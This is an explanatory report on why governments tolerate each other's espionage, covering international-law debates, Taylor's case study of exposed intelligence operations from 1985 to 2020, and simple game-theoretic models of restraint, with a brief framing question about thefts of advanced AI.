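# Why states tolerate each other's espionage, and whether advanced AI would change that

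## What does it mean for states to tolerate espionage?

Espionage is the secret collection, by or for a government, of information that another state wants to protect. Governments have practised it since the beginning of recorded history. Nearly all of them still do, and nearly all treat it as a grave crime when they are the target. Soviet law punished it with seven to fifteen years in prison or death, and American law allows a death sentence for passing defence secrets to a foreign power. Yet Demarest (1996), in *Espionage in International Law*, found that states rarely outlaw espionage as such, only espionage against themselves.

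A government may jail a foreign agent for doing what its own officers do in that agent's home capital. In *The Unresolved Equation of Espionage and International Law*, Radsan (2007), a former CIA lawyer, calls this a "classic double-standard", a phrase he takes from the military writer Roger Scott. Yet after the agent is imprisoned or sent home, the two governments usually carry on trading, negotiating and exchanging ambassadors.

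It is unclear whether states would show that restraint over a more valuable kind of secret. Advanced AI here means AI capable enough that leading in it might shift the military or economic balance between major powers. It could be that no government would tolerate a rival stealing it, or that governments would treat the theft like other espionage.

### What counts as espionage

The definition above covers any method, including recruiting a clerk, tapping a cable, using a satellite, or breaking into a computer network. Terry's *The Riddle of the Sands*, a long article on spying and international law, uses a very similar definition. Demarest preferred a narrower one, in which espionage requires a person who deceives others to collect intelligence, so a spy plane gathers intelligence without committing espionage. His distinction has a legal basis, since the laws of war reserve their harsh treatment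 of spies for personal deceit. But his definition would leave out much of what governments now take from each other, and we need to explain how governments react to those losses.

A state that tolerates espionage does not thereby agree to tolerate covert action, which is secret activity that aims to change events abroad, through sabotage, killing or political interference, for example. The same agencies often carry out both. The American statute, which Radsan quotes, defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden, and it expressly excludes acquiring intelligence. The CIA, for example, has funded political parties in Italian elections, tried to assassinate Fidel Castro and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua.

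The victim can't always tell spying from sabotage. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, quotes the Pentagon's chief lawyer as saying in 2020 that intelligence work and cyber operations share many techniques. When an intruder gets into a power company's network, the company's government has to guess whether the aim is to gather information or cause damage.

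Commercial espionage is state spying that hands foreign companies' secrets to the spying state's own companies. It is defined by who receives the secret, not by who loses it. Stealing missile drawings from an arms manufacturer is commercial espionage if the spy passes them to a competing manufacturer, but not if the spy passes them to an air force so that it can plan against the missile. In 2015 the G20 governments declared that no country should conduct commercial espionage by computer, and the United States and China made each other a similar promise that September.

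What the spy obtains also matters. Informing espionage reveals what a rival has or intends, while transferring espionage gives the spy the rival's capability. The American U-2 flights that regularly photographed Soviet territory from 1956 to 1960 were informing espionage, because they taught planners a great deal about Soviet forces but gave them no Soviet weapons. The atomic secrets that the Rosenbergs, an American couple, passed to Moscow are an example of transferring espionage, because such secrets are valuable to a state without a bomb mainly for helping it build one sooner. Many thefts do both, since a stolen design shows what the rival can build and helps the thief build it.

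Informing espionage can be harmful too. In *The Liberty to Spy*, Lubin (2020) recalls that the international lawyer Julius Stone welcomed spying with a "red-light" function but wanted to limit spying with a "green-light" function. The first seems to mean spying that discourages a government from attacking, and the second spying that encourages or enables an attack. The same photograph of an airfield could do either. The danger is probably greatest when a spy reports that a rival is about to pull ahead. Such news might tempt a government into a preventive attack, one made now because it expects the rival to be stronger later.

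### What tolerance is, and why it is not consent

Tolerating espionage here means objecting to it and punishing the individuals involved while leaving wider relations with the sponsoring state largely intact. The form of punishment depends mostly on the agent's cover. *The Legality of International Espionage Based on the Nature of the Target* (Ribeiro Pereira and Silva da Silva, 2025) describes the usual pattern. An intelligence officer with diplomatic status has immunity from prosecution, so the host government expels him. An officer without that status can go to prison, and may eventually go home in a swap for a spy the other side holds.

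Lassa Oppenheim, whose treatise trained generations of international lawyers, wrote that a spy cannot plead his government's orders as an excuse, and that his government will never intervene for him because it cannot officially admit to having sent him. This is deniability, the sponsoring government's ability to avoid acknowledging an operation even when the other government knows who did it. Attribution means establishing who did it, which a government may do privately, publicly or not at all. A government must make at least a private attribution to tolerate espionage, because it cannot tolerate a theft that it never notices or can't trace to anyone.

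"Largely intact" is a deliberately loose standard. It allows for expelling a few diplomats or giving an angry speech, but not for breaking off relations, imposing broad sanctions or using force. Some cases are harder to classify. When Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, Washington first claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, then admitted the truth and tacitly accepted Moscow's right to punish him. This was the standard pattern, but the affair also wrecked a Paris summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev and damaged relations, so it is debatable whether the Soviets had tolerated the flights.

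Tolerating espionage is different from consenting to it. A state that consented to foreign spying would have no reason to prosecute the spies, protest to their government or pay for a counterintelligence service to hunt them. Consent would also bind the state in future cases, whereas a government that drops one case remains free to pursue the next. Nor does tolerance require goodwill. A government may drop a case because it benefits from doing so or because it is powerless to do anything else. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and this is the main difficulty in explaining why states tolerate espionage.

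### The argument over the law

International law has odd rules for wartime spies. Under the 1907 Hague rules, an army may punish a spy it catches in the act, but only after a trial. If the spy rejoins his own army and the enemy captures him later, he is a prisoner of war and may not be punished for the earlier spying. Demarest calls this a "noncrime crime". No general treaty covers espionage in peacetime. A treaty to suppress every form of espionage was proposed in 1880, while the Institute of International Law was preparing a manual on how armies should fight, but the proposal failed.

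Lawyers have taken three positions on whether international law forbids espionage, and a 1962 volume of essays, which followed the U-2 affair, contains a version of each. Quincy Wright held that agents who enter another state's territory in breach of its laws also breach international law, because states must respect each other's territorial integrity and political independence. Stone found no sufficient ground for calling espionage forbidden, and described a system in which states tolerate each other's espionage. Richard Falk thought it had "the peculiar quality of being tolerated but illegal", and doubted that arguing about its legality was much use.

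Stone's side relies on a 1927 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French and a Turkish ship had collided, killing eight Turkish citizens, and the court decided that Turkey could try the French officer because no rule prohibited it. The court held that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed. If states are free to do whatever no rule forbids, and no treaty or settled custom forbids spying, then they are free to spy. Some writers go further and treat the universal habit of spying as a custom that permits it.

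Terry thinks this is the wrong question. He would ask what a particular spy did and whether a state may do that on foreign soil, rather than whether espionage in general is lawful. In his view, a state that sends agents abroad to collect secrets is exercising governmental power on another state's territory, where only the local state has the right to enforce its will. He argues that most peacetime spying, and perhaps all of it, is therefore plainly unlawful. The 1927 judgment that supports Stone's side supports Terry too, because the court also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless some rule permits it. So does testimony from people who had no motive to give it. In 1960, weeks after the United States lost a spy plane over Russia, Secretary of State Christian Herter told the Senate that "all espionage is a violation of sovereignty".

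A rule can remain in force even if everyone breaks it, so the fact that all states spy doesn't refute Terry's case. The lack of any ruling on whether espionage is lawful is a bigger problem for it. The International Court of Justice came closest in 1980, when Iran cited alleged American spying from the embassy in Tehran to justify the seizure of the hostages. The court rejected this justification without deciding whether the spying was lawful. Iran had not substantiated the charge, and diplomatic law in any case provides its own remedies when diplomats abuse their position, such as expelling them.

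Radsan raises a different objection, this one to the claim that spying is lawful. If it were, he says, no state should prosecute spies. Lubin answers with a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a claim-right, which puts other people under a duty, and a liberty, which means only that the holder has no duty to refrain. A chess player is at liberty to take the opponent's queen, and the opponent is equally at liberty to prevent it. On Lubin's account, states have a liberty to spy in peacetime but nobody has a duty to put up with it, so a government can send its own spies and jail those of other states without contradiction.

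The liberty covers only collection, not covert action, and a state abuses it by spying to serve somebody's personal interests, to advance corporate interests, to commit some other international wrong or to exploit post-colonial relations. Lubin's theory fits what governments do better than its rivals do, which is unsurprising because he designed it to capture existing practice. Wright and Terry dispute whether states have a duty not to intrude, and calling the practice a liberty assumes that states have no such duty. Lubin supports this assumption by arguing that the international order depends on intelligence. Christopher Baker makes the related argument that spying lets states check whether others keep their treaties. Even if both are right that spying is useful, it takes a further argument to show that it is lawful.

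Ribeiro Pereira and Silva da Silva propose a compromise in which spying is legal unless diplomats are the spies or the targets. They base this exception on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects missions and requires them to respect local law. But they also quote an intelligence scholar who says that every embassy has spies, so the exception would cover a lot of espionage.

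### Have recent statements on cyber espionage changed anything?

A hacker can copy a foreign ministry's files without leaving home, which has reopened the old dispute about territory. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by a group of legal experts, concluded in 2017 that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method might. Most of the experts thought that merely copying data does not violate the target state's sovereignty if it has no harmful effects there. The American government has taken a similar position for a decade. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, traces this position to a 2016 speech in which the State Department's legal adviser said that remote operations on devices abroad are not automatically unlawful.

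In February 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that takes the opposite view on behalf of its 55 members. It holds that taking data from servers in another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, whether or not the intrusion does damage. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that this makes the Tallinn view very hard to sustain. A violation of sovereignty has never required damage, he points out. An unauthorised overflight breaches sovereignty even if it damages nothing, and when a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023, American officials called it a clear violation of international law without alleging any harm. Anyone who claims an exception for hacking therefore has to show that states have accepted one.

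More governments have now stated their views publicly. *Mapping the Position* counts 27 states that have individually set out a view on sovereignty in cyberspace, besides the African Union's members. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* adds statements from Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea before a United Nations session in 2025. Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full to what states do online, a general claim that a government could probably combine with either view of spying. At least one national position in CCDCOE's collection is more specific and treats the interception of telecommunications as a wrongful act in itself.

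This weakens one American argument. In 2020 the Pentagon's lawyer reasoned that many states' public silence about known intrusions meant there was no agreed prohibition, and fewer states are silent now. But Terry's count of opponents is less solid than it looks. He includes China and Russia because they objected to a clause in a cybercrime treaty that lets one state reach data in another, which falls well short of declaring spying illegal. If he is right to count them, the opponents include two states he calls well known for massive cyber espionage, as well as France and Iran, which reject any damage threshold outright and which he describes as major cyber actors. The statements have strengthened the case for illegality, but they are not evidence that anyone has stopped spying or begun to punish it differently.

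### Why the law does not explain the restraint

If Wright and Terry are right that spying is unlawful, the victim may demand reparation or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits in response to a breach. If Stone is right instead, the victim may still cancel a summit, expel diplomats or suspend trade talks, because no general rule obliges one state to stay on good terms with another. Lubin's theory explicitly includes the freedom to respond. Whichever of them is right about the law, a government that wanted to retaliate against the sponsor would have lawful ways to do so, so something other than a lack of legal options must explain its usual restraint.

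The treatment of commercial espionage also suggests that law does not explain why states tolerate spying. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that general international law does not distinguish between stealing for companies and stealing for governments. Governments still make that distinction, as the promises of 2015 show. The lack of a treaty does not explain tolerance either, since states chose not to write one. Ashley Deeks, whom Lubin quotes, thinks they judged that unregulated spying brought them large benefits and few drawbacks. Those incentives could explain their tolerance.

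States may tolerate espionage out of reciprocity. Every state spies and wants to continue, so each may go easy on others because it expects the same treatment in return. Secrecy may matter more, because governments can settle a discovery quietly if it stays out of public view. Or governments may put up with being watched because a rival that knows more about them has less to fear. It is also possible that victims tolerate espionage only because they have no better option, and would punish the sponsor if they could do so without too much harm to themselves.

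## What happens between governments when spies are caught?

All of these explanations assume that governments tolerate espionage. Single cases can't settle whether they do, because quiet expulsions are as easy to find as wrecked summits. Chris Taylor, a former Australian national security official, tried to measure the damage across cases in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020* (2025), research he began at Harvard's Belfer Center. He collected operations that came to light between 1985 and April 2020 and rated how much each one harmed relations between the sponsor and the victim.

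The harm was minor or negligible in 148 of 174 operations (85%), significant in 16, critical in 10 and catastrophic in none.

### How Taylor chose and rated the cases

Taylor looked for intelligence operations by one state against another. He counted recruited agents, intercepted communications and hacking, but also defections, sabotage, killings and political interference, because he wanted to cover what intelligence agencies do in practice. He included some economic espionage where it was an important issue between governments. He left out spying on international organisations, spying for non-state groups, and cases where he couldn't tell whether an intelligence agency was responsible, such as the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. He also left out all US-Soviet cases from the Cold War.

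Taylor started with 176 cases from 28 sponsoring countries and dropped two. One was an allegation that Nelson Mandela had worked with British intelligence, which embarrassed the accuser rather than Britain. The other was the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, which he found impossible to rate. The effect might have been negligible because relations between Iran and Israel could hardly get worse, but there were also claims that the killings had provoked Iran to plan terrorist attacks in East Africa.

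He adapted his scale from the risk tables that intelligence agencies use when they plan operations:

| Rating | Expulsions and protests | Sanctions | Wider relations | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | None | Unaffected | 148, including minor |
| Minor | A few expulsions, usually of those involved; a perfunctory protest | Small | Recover in days or weeks | See above |
| Significant | Expulsions beyond those involved; real anger | Substantial, usually on particular people or groups | Some damage outside intelligence; recover over months | 16 |
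| Critical | Scores or hundreds of expulsions; closed facilities; vitriol | Measurable economic harm | Damage across many policy areas; no recovery for years | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Changed alliances, possibly war | Not specified | Transformed for five years or more | 0 |

The two lowest ratings closely match this report's definition of tolerance. A "critical" rating means that tolerance failed, and a "significant" rating is borderline. Many cases show signs of more than one level, so each rating is Taylor's overall judgement of the case.

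The Belfer Center's case file for the study gives many examples of the usual outcome. In December 1987 the FBI detained a Chinese diplomat who thought he was meeting a source with access to secret American documents. Washington expelled him and a colleague, the first such expulsions since the two countries restored relations in 1979, but didn't publicise their names. The State Department said relations were unchanged and it considered the case closed.

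Governments often tolerated transferring espionage too. Noshir Gowadia, a designer of the B-2 bomber, sold China military secrets about stealth technology and helped Chinese engineers with their own designs. An American court sentenced him to 32 years in prison, but Taylor found no American action against China. Of the 29 Chinese operations against the United States in the file, Taylor rated 24 negligible, two minor and three significant. The significant ones were the hacking of American companies that led to the 2014 indictment of Chinese officers, the breach of the US government's personnel office, and a campaign to steal aircraft-engine technology.

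### What made the serious cases serious

"Serious" here refers to both critical and significant cases, which Taylor analyses together. The sponsor's actions mattered more than any other factor he measured. He judged 65% of the serious operations to be especially egregious, compared with 9% of the rest.

By his count, 17 of the 26 involved violence, destruction or the personal communications of a foreign leader. In 1985, for example, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, accidentally killing a crew member and souring relations with New Zealand for decades. Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, and in 2018 tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Four other cases were intelligence successes big enough to alarm any victim, such as Robert Hanssen's spying for Russia from inside the FBI. Two involved Israel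 secretly acquiring friendly countries' passports for use in other operations.

Ordinary human spying rarely caused this much trouble. More than 98% of those cases ended with minor or negligible harm, compared with a third of the covert action cases. Human spying makes up 9% of the serious cases, covert action 26%, and intercepted communications and hacking 43%. The last figure probably overstates the danger of electronic spying because, as Taylor points out, the press seldom hears of minor electronic cases. His electronic category also includes attacks as well as spying, such as the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia and North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.

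By the definitions used here, about 14 of the 26 serious cases were espionage and 10 were covert action, with two hard to place. Half of the espionage cases came from one leak in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, the American eavesdropping agency, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's files. That leaves about seven cases in 35 years in which Taylor found that exposed espionage had seriously damaged relations. Consequences were unusually severe in 2011–15, largely because of Snowden, and then returned to about their earlier level.

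### Did friendship, power or publicity matter?

Spying on allies and friends had serious consequences in 18.9% of cases, or 21.4% for allies alone. The figure was 12.5% for adversaries and 6.4% for neutral countries. Taylor's summary ranks adversaries as safer targets than neutrals, but spying on adversaries had serious consequences about twice as often.

The ranking doesn't support strong conclusions. Taylor lists seven serious cases between allies or friends, but four came from Snowden's files, so allies may react less strongly in normal times. His three serious cases between adversaries were all cyberattacks rather than espionage. Hostile states such as India and Pakistan also have little cooperation left to suspend when they catch each other's spies, so a negligible rating is weak evidence of tolerance.

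Victims that were stronger than the state spying on them did not punish it more often. Exposure had serious consequences in 15.7% of cases where the victim was weaker than the sponsor, 15% where they were about equal and 10.3% where the victim was stronger. Weakness therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason victims put up with spying. The United States took no visible action against Ecuador or El Salvador when American officials passed them secrets, though it could surely have punished either country at little risk.

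But this doesn't rule out that victims lack a better option. A strong state can have a lot to lose from a quarrel, and Taylor's measure of power doesn't capture that. Also, in many of his cases where the victim was stronger, the United States had caught human agents, who seldom cause a crisis no matter who sends them.

Taylor classed 83% of the cases with serious consequences as "very public", compared with 10% of the rest. He thinks the consequences usually caused the publicity. This is plausible, because "very public" means that coverage persisted and spread, and an angry government gives the press more to cover. But sometimes press coverage came before the consequences. In May 2004 a code clerk at Japan's consulate in Shanghai killed himself after Chinese intelligence officers tried to blackmail him. Japan protested privately, and condemned China publicly only after the Japanese media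 reported the story 19 months later.

In a similar quarrel with China in 2005, Russia arrested three executives whom it accused of obtaining space technology for Chinese intelligence. Both governments suppressed most news of the affair, and Moscow quietly asked the Chinese officers to leave. Taylor can't establish how often publicity would have forced a harsher response in such cases.

The sponsor's reply also seemed to make a difference. Sponsors denied responsibility in 68% of the serious cases and 41% of the others, and refused to confirm or deny it in 27% and 49% respectively. Taylor concludes that an unrepentant reply is safer than denial, but sponsors first responded that way in only two of the 26 serious cases and 8% of the others.

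These percentages imply that a serious outcome followed roughly 22% of denials, 14% of unrepentant replies and 9% of "no comment" replies. On these numbers, saying nothing was the safest course. The difference between denial and unrepentance is too uncertain to support advice, since a couple of cases either way would change it.

Sponsors tend to deny the operations that would cause outrage anyway, so the figure for denial doesn't show that denial makes victims angrier either. France denied sinking the *Rainbow Warrior*, and Russia denied trying to kill Skripal. Admitting to these operations openly would probably not have gone down better. These figures are therefore weak evidence on whether deniability helps governments avoid a confrontation.

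### Why Brazil was angry and Mexico was not

Taylor also asked whether the exposure came at an awkward time and whether the victim was particularly sensitive about spying or about the sponsor. The timing was notable in 52% of the serious cases and 17% of the others. Awkward timing could calm a dispute as well as inflame it. In August 2007 a German magazine reported that Chinese military hackers had broken into the chancellery's computers, just as Chancellor Angela Merkel was visiting Beijing. China's premier expressed regret, and the visit ended with new economic agreements.

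Sensitivity was present in 60% of the critical cases and 21% of the minor and negligible ones. Two of Snowden's disclosures may illustrate this. The NSA had monitored the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. It had also spied on Enrique Peña Nieto of Mexico while he was a presidential candidate, and on his predecessor.

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington and told the United Nations that American spying broke international law. The dispute also threatened Brazil's defence cooperation with the United States and Boeing's hoped-for sale of fighter jets. Mexico summoned the American ambassador and demanded an investigation, but within two months both governments had let the matter drop. Taylor rated the consequences significant in Brazil's case and minor in Mexico's.

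The Brazilian and Mexican cases looked nearly identical. Both countries were friendly to the United States and weaker than it, both operations targeted leaders, both became public during the same uproar, and Washington avoided confirming either. Taylor classed Brazil as more sensitive than Mexico. Many Brazilians, including Rousseff, associated intelligence work with repression under the former military dictatorship. Rousseff was also unpopular, had just faced mass protests and had an election coming in 2014, so she had good reason to be seen standing up to Washington. An analyst Taylor cites attributed Mexico's restraint to a new maturity and self-confidence in its dealings with the United States.

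A less flattering possibility is that Mexico depended far more on trade with the United States and couldn't risk a quarrel. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, but it does show that two governments can respond very differently to almost the same act, and that domestic politics can matter as much as what the spies took. Even Brazil's anger faded. James Clapper, then America's intelligence chief, thought that intelligence relations had stabilised by the 2016 Olympics in Rio.

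### How far can we trust the figures?

The study probably exaggerates how often espionage damages relations. Taylor could count only the cases that became public, and governments often deal with spies privately or ignore what they find. Those missing cases presumably did less damage on average than the public ones. The study also includes covert action. Without the 10 serious covert action cases, the serious share falls from 15% to about 10%, and some of the remaining cases aren't pure espionage.

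Some of the critical ratings also look too high. On Taylor's scale, relations should take years to recover after a critical case. But Merkel, whose phone the NSA had allegedly monitored since 2002, made a tense visit to Washington about seven months after the story broke. Another critical case is Australia's alleged bugging of East Timor's government during talks over their maritime boundary. Taylor says this rating reflects Australia's legal setbacks as much as the damage to relations.

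Other flaws have the opposite effect, making governments look more tolerant than they are. Many cases are rated negligible because Taylor could identify no specific action by the victim. A government that retaliated quietly, say by blocking a deal months later or stepping up its own spying, would look tolerant in the data. Rating cases separately also misses their cumulative effect. Washington responded mildly to Chinese spying for three decades and more harshly from 2014, and Taylor suspects that the long series of discoveries may have helped turn American opinion against China.

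The exclusion of US-Soviet cases is harder to judge because it removes many routine arrests, but also the rivalry in which a crisis would have been most dangerous. Taylor names three exposures over the past 120 years that might count as catastrophic: Serbian intelligence's sponsorship of the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, the Anglo-American coup in Iran in 1953, and the shooting down of the U-2 in 1960. All three fall outside his period, and only the U-2 flights were espionage. Leaving out US-Soviet cases probably makes exposure look somewhat safer than it is between hostile superpowers.

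Taylor's figures are good evidence of what usually happens, but finding no catastrophes among 174 cases doesn't rule out a small chance of one. If one exposure in a hundred were catastrophic, a random sample of 174 would still contain none about 17% of the time, and this sample isn't random. That small chance might be what matters most when the secret is valuable enough.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for Taylor's explanation than for his totals. He already knew how each victim had reacted when he judged how egregious the operation was, and he admits that a strong reaction may have made an operation look worse. This would exaggerate the link between egregiousness and reaction. But his judgments didn't always match the reactions. He rated the surveillance of Mexico's leaders as especially egregious despite the mild response, and also Australia's alleged bugging of the Chinese embassy in Canberra,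 which had negligible consequences. The finding about violence is more reliable, because whether somebody died doesn't depend on how the victim's government felt about it.

The study also measures only relations between the two governments. In *Not so risky after all* (2025), an article in The Strategist, Taylor notes that exposure can do other harm, including losing intelligence and endangering the people involved. A sponsor might therefore have good reasons to be cautious even if it expects the victim to tolerate the spying.

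### Have things changed since 2020?

Taylor later applied his method to six newer cases, with results up to 2024. Three had negligible consequences: a German intelligence officer accused of spying for Russia, a State Department contractor accused of spying, apparently for Ethiopia, and a former American ambassador who had spied for Cuba since 1981. Russia's alleged recruitment of a Bulgarian politician had minor consequences. The Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023 had significant consequences, since the US secretary of state cancelled a trip to Beijing and Washington sanctioned six Chinese firms.

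The remaining case was an alleged Indian programme to assassinate Sikh separatists, and its consequences depended on the victim. A gunman killed Hardeep Singh Nijjar in British Columbia in June 2023, and Canada's prime minister publicly accused India that September. India called the claim absurd and threatened to strip 41 Canadian diplomats of immunity, which forced them to leave. In October 2024 each country expelled six of the other's diplomats. American prosecutors also uncovered a plot to kill an American citizen in New York, but President Biden raised it privately with India's prime minister, and India set up an inquiry. Taylor rated the consequences critical for India's relations with Canada and minor for those with the United States.

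The plot in the United States failed and the one in Canada succeeded, which must explain some of the difference. Taylor also suggests that Washington and Delhi had shared strategic interests that Ottawa and Delhi lacked, and that India's furious reply damaged relations with Canada as much as the original accusation did. He takes the six cases as support for his earlier conclusions, and they fit well enough. But he picked them for their variety, so they can't be used to judge whether serious consequences have become more common.

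Governments may find large-scale hacking harder to tolerate, since the hackers are usually out of reach and the victim may fear sabotage as well as spying. In late 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had entered about a dozen American federal agencies through widely used software from the company SolarWinds. Some senators talked of an act of war. The Biden administration responded in April 2021 with sanctions and expulsions, but these also punished Russia for other actions, so nobody can say how it would have responded to the hacking alone.

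That same year the administration was milder towards China over an arguably more reckless breach of Microsoft's email software. It relied on indictments and joint criticism with allies. Both responses were much weaker than the talk of war had suggested. The administration may have been milder towards China because a confrontation with it would be more damaging, which would support the view that victims hold back when they have no better option.

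## Does spying by everyone restrain the response?

In May 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump, on his flight home from meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, whether he had raised China's cyberattacks. Trump said he had, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. The Daily Beast's *Trump Gives Bonkers Approval to Massive Foreign Spying Ops* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We spy like hell on them, too." His staff had thrown away every badge and pin the Chinese had issued to people boarding the plane.

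He repeated the point on 19 November, before a meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. "We spy on China. They spy on us," he told Fox News, according to the Hindustan Times. He said he saw no sense in asking China to stop, because the Chinese would ask him to stop too and he didn't know if he would.

People often confuse two conclusions they draw from the fact that everyone spies. The first is that a state that spies cannot credibly condemn spying. The second is that a state that retaliates hard must expect the same treatment when another state catches its spies. Only the second is reciprocity, because it depends on other states responding in kind. A government that didn't mind looking hypocritical could ignore the first but would still have to worry about the second.

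Trump's remarks mostly illustrate the first. He accepted that the United States was in no position to object and wanted it to keep spying, but he didn't say he was holding back to protect American spies.

### Does hypocrisy hold governments back?

American officials reasoned similarly before Trump. After hackers, probably Chinese, stole records on more than 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, James Clapper told senators in September 2015 that the United States practised cyber espionage too and that "people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks", FedScoop reported. Senator John McCain asked whether this meant that others should be free to steal from the United States. Clapper was still using the phrase in January 2017, when he called the breach espionage rather than an attack. C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks*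 (2017) also reports him saying that the main response had been to warn people of the risks and improve defences.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior government lawyer, took this argument further after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In *Self-Delusion on the Russia Hack*, published in The Dispatch, he wrote that the United States had "no principled basis to complain" because it hacks foreign governments on a huge scale every day. He recalled that Russian hackers had got into unclassified email at the White House and the State and Defense Departments in 2014 and 2015. The Obama administration classed this as traditional espionage and did not retaliate.

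But fear of looking hypocritical can't be much of a restraint on its own. Few governments seem embarrassed by the double standard. Washington punished Russia after SolarWinds, and Taylor rated the consequences of the personnel-office breach as significant, despite Clapper's remark about glass houses. Embarrassment probably affects what officials say more than what they do. It also gives them a convenient excuse when they want to avoid a confrontation for other reasons.

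Goldsmith offers one such reason. He argues that Washington had already tried sanctions and indictments, and that anything much stronger risked a Russian response that could leave the United States worse off, because it depends heavily on poorly defended networks. He thinks this explains the Obama administration's caution. This is the second claim, and it doesn't require anyone to feel hypocritical. Washington would have had much less to fear if American networks had been secure, even though it would have been just as hypocritical.

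### What would a government lose by retaliating?

A simple original example, with invented numbers, shows when fear of the consequences would restrain a government from retaliating. Suppose two governments spy on each other year after year, and one catches the other's spies. Retaliating against the other government would bring a one-off gain, b, which might include public approval at home and the satisfaction of looking tough. But it would also end the two governments' tolerance of each other's spying, and the retaliating government would lose L in every later year as a result.

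Governments usually care less about next year than about this one. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year relative to this year. A loss of L next year then counts as δL today, a loss the year after counts as δ²L, and so on. These losses add up to δL/(1 − δ), so restraint pays if:

b ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

If b = 3 and L = 1, δ must be at least 0.75 for the state to hold back. At 0.75, the discounted future losses add up to 3, the same as the gain from retaliating. A government facing an election next month might have a much lower δ, in which case it would retaliate. Political scientists call the weight of later dealings on today's decision the shadow of the future.

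If a rupture would end spying on both sides, then L = g + c − h, where g is the value of the intelligence the government collects from its rival each year, c is the value of other cooperation, such as trade, and h is the harm it suffers from the rival's spying. With g = 2, c = 2 and h = 3, L is 1. The table shows the effect of changing these numbers while b stays at 3.

| Situation | L | Restraint pays if δ is at least |
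|---|---|---|
| Starting case: g = 2, c = 2, h = 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cooperation is worth more: c = 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The rival's spying does more harm: h = 4 | 0 | Never |
| A rupture ends cooperation but no spying | 2 | 0.6 |

A state that loses more from the arrangement than it gains has no reason to tolerate spying, however much it cares about the future. In the starting case, the government loses 3 from mutual spying and gains only 2, but it holds back because it would also lose trade in a rupture. In the last row, both sides keep spying after a rupture, as they probably would. The government then has no spying of its own to protect by holding back, so only the value of cooperation restrains it.

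The example also assumes that a rupture is permanent. If relations recovered within three years, the government in the starting case would lose less than 3 in total and would always retaliate. Taylor found that relations usually recover within days or weeks, though that was mostly after mild responses. Harsher retaliation might do more lasting damage.

Trump touched on both reasons for restraint in his November interview. He said that the United States spies better than China does, in effect claiming that g is larger than h. He also said, as Yeni Şafak reported, "We do a lot of business with China," and that business is part of c. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'* points out that he gave no evidence for the comparison.

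In practice nobody can measure these quantities well. A government knows about its own successes, but not about thefts it has failed to detect, so it will tend to underestimate h and tolerate more spying than it should. The public may make the opposite mistake. *Quick Thoughts on the Russia Hack* (Goldsmith 2020) observes that Americans hear far more about foreign hacking of the United States than about American hacking abroad. Voters who see the losses but not the gains will want more retaliation than their government does.

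### When would leaders stop ignoring spies?

Governments can tolerate a little spying and object to a lot, but the example treats spying as all or nothing. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models this partial tolerance. The *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published the paper online in 2025. In the 2024 draft, each of two states has a Case Officer, who spies on the other state, and an Executive, who decides what to do about foreign spies.

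The game works as follows:

1. Each officer chooses how much to spy, x, from 0 to 1.
2. The other state's Executive discovers the spying with probability x, so an officer who spies more is more likely to get caught.
3. An Executive who discovers spying can ignore it, in which case the game continues, or act against it, which ends the game and all spying on both sides.

In each round, the officer gains x and the rival Executive loses x. An Executive who discovers spying and ignores it also gains α, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the value of keeping relations undisturbed.

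The Executive is indifferent between ignoring spying and acting on it when the level of spying is at the tacit threshold, x* = α(1 − δ)/[δ(1 − α)]. An officer who stays at this threshold can spy indefinitely. One who spies at the maximum level, x = 1, gains 1 immediately, but the Executive is certain to discover him and end the game. Officers therefore prefer restraint if δ ≤ α/(1 − α). If this condition holds in both states, each quietly ignores the other's limited spying, an outcome that bin Oslan and Johnson call "Open Secrets".

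If α is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67. An officer who respects it collects about 1.33 over the whole game, more than the 1 he would get by going all out. If δ rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to about 0.17 and respecting it brings him only about 0.83, so he goes all out and the arrangement collapses. Patience therefore makes tolerance harder in this model, the opposite of its effect in the earlier example.

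The models differ because these Executives expect to lose from the arrangement in every future round. They suffer from all the spying but gain α only when they discover spying and ignore it. They ignore spies for the immediate benefit, so the more they care about later losses, the less spying they will tolerate. Limiting α to those rounds seems unrealistic, since trade continues in years when nobody catches a spy. If Executives received α in every round, a patient one could have good reason to preserve the relationship.

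Executives in the model also gain nothing from their own officers' spying, so they hold back to preserve good relations, not to protect their own intelligence. The model therefore shows how a tacit limit on spying could work, but it doesn't show that states tolerate spying because they want to spy themselves.

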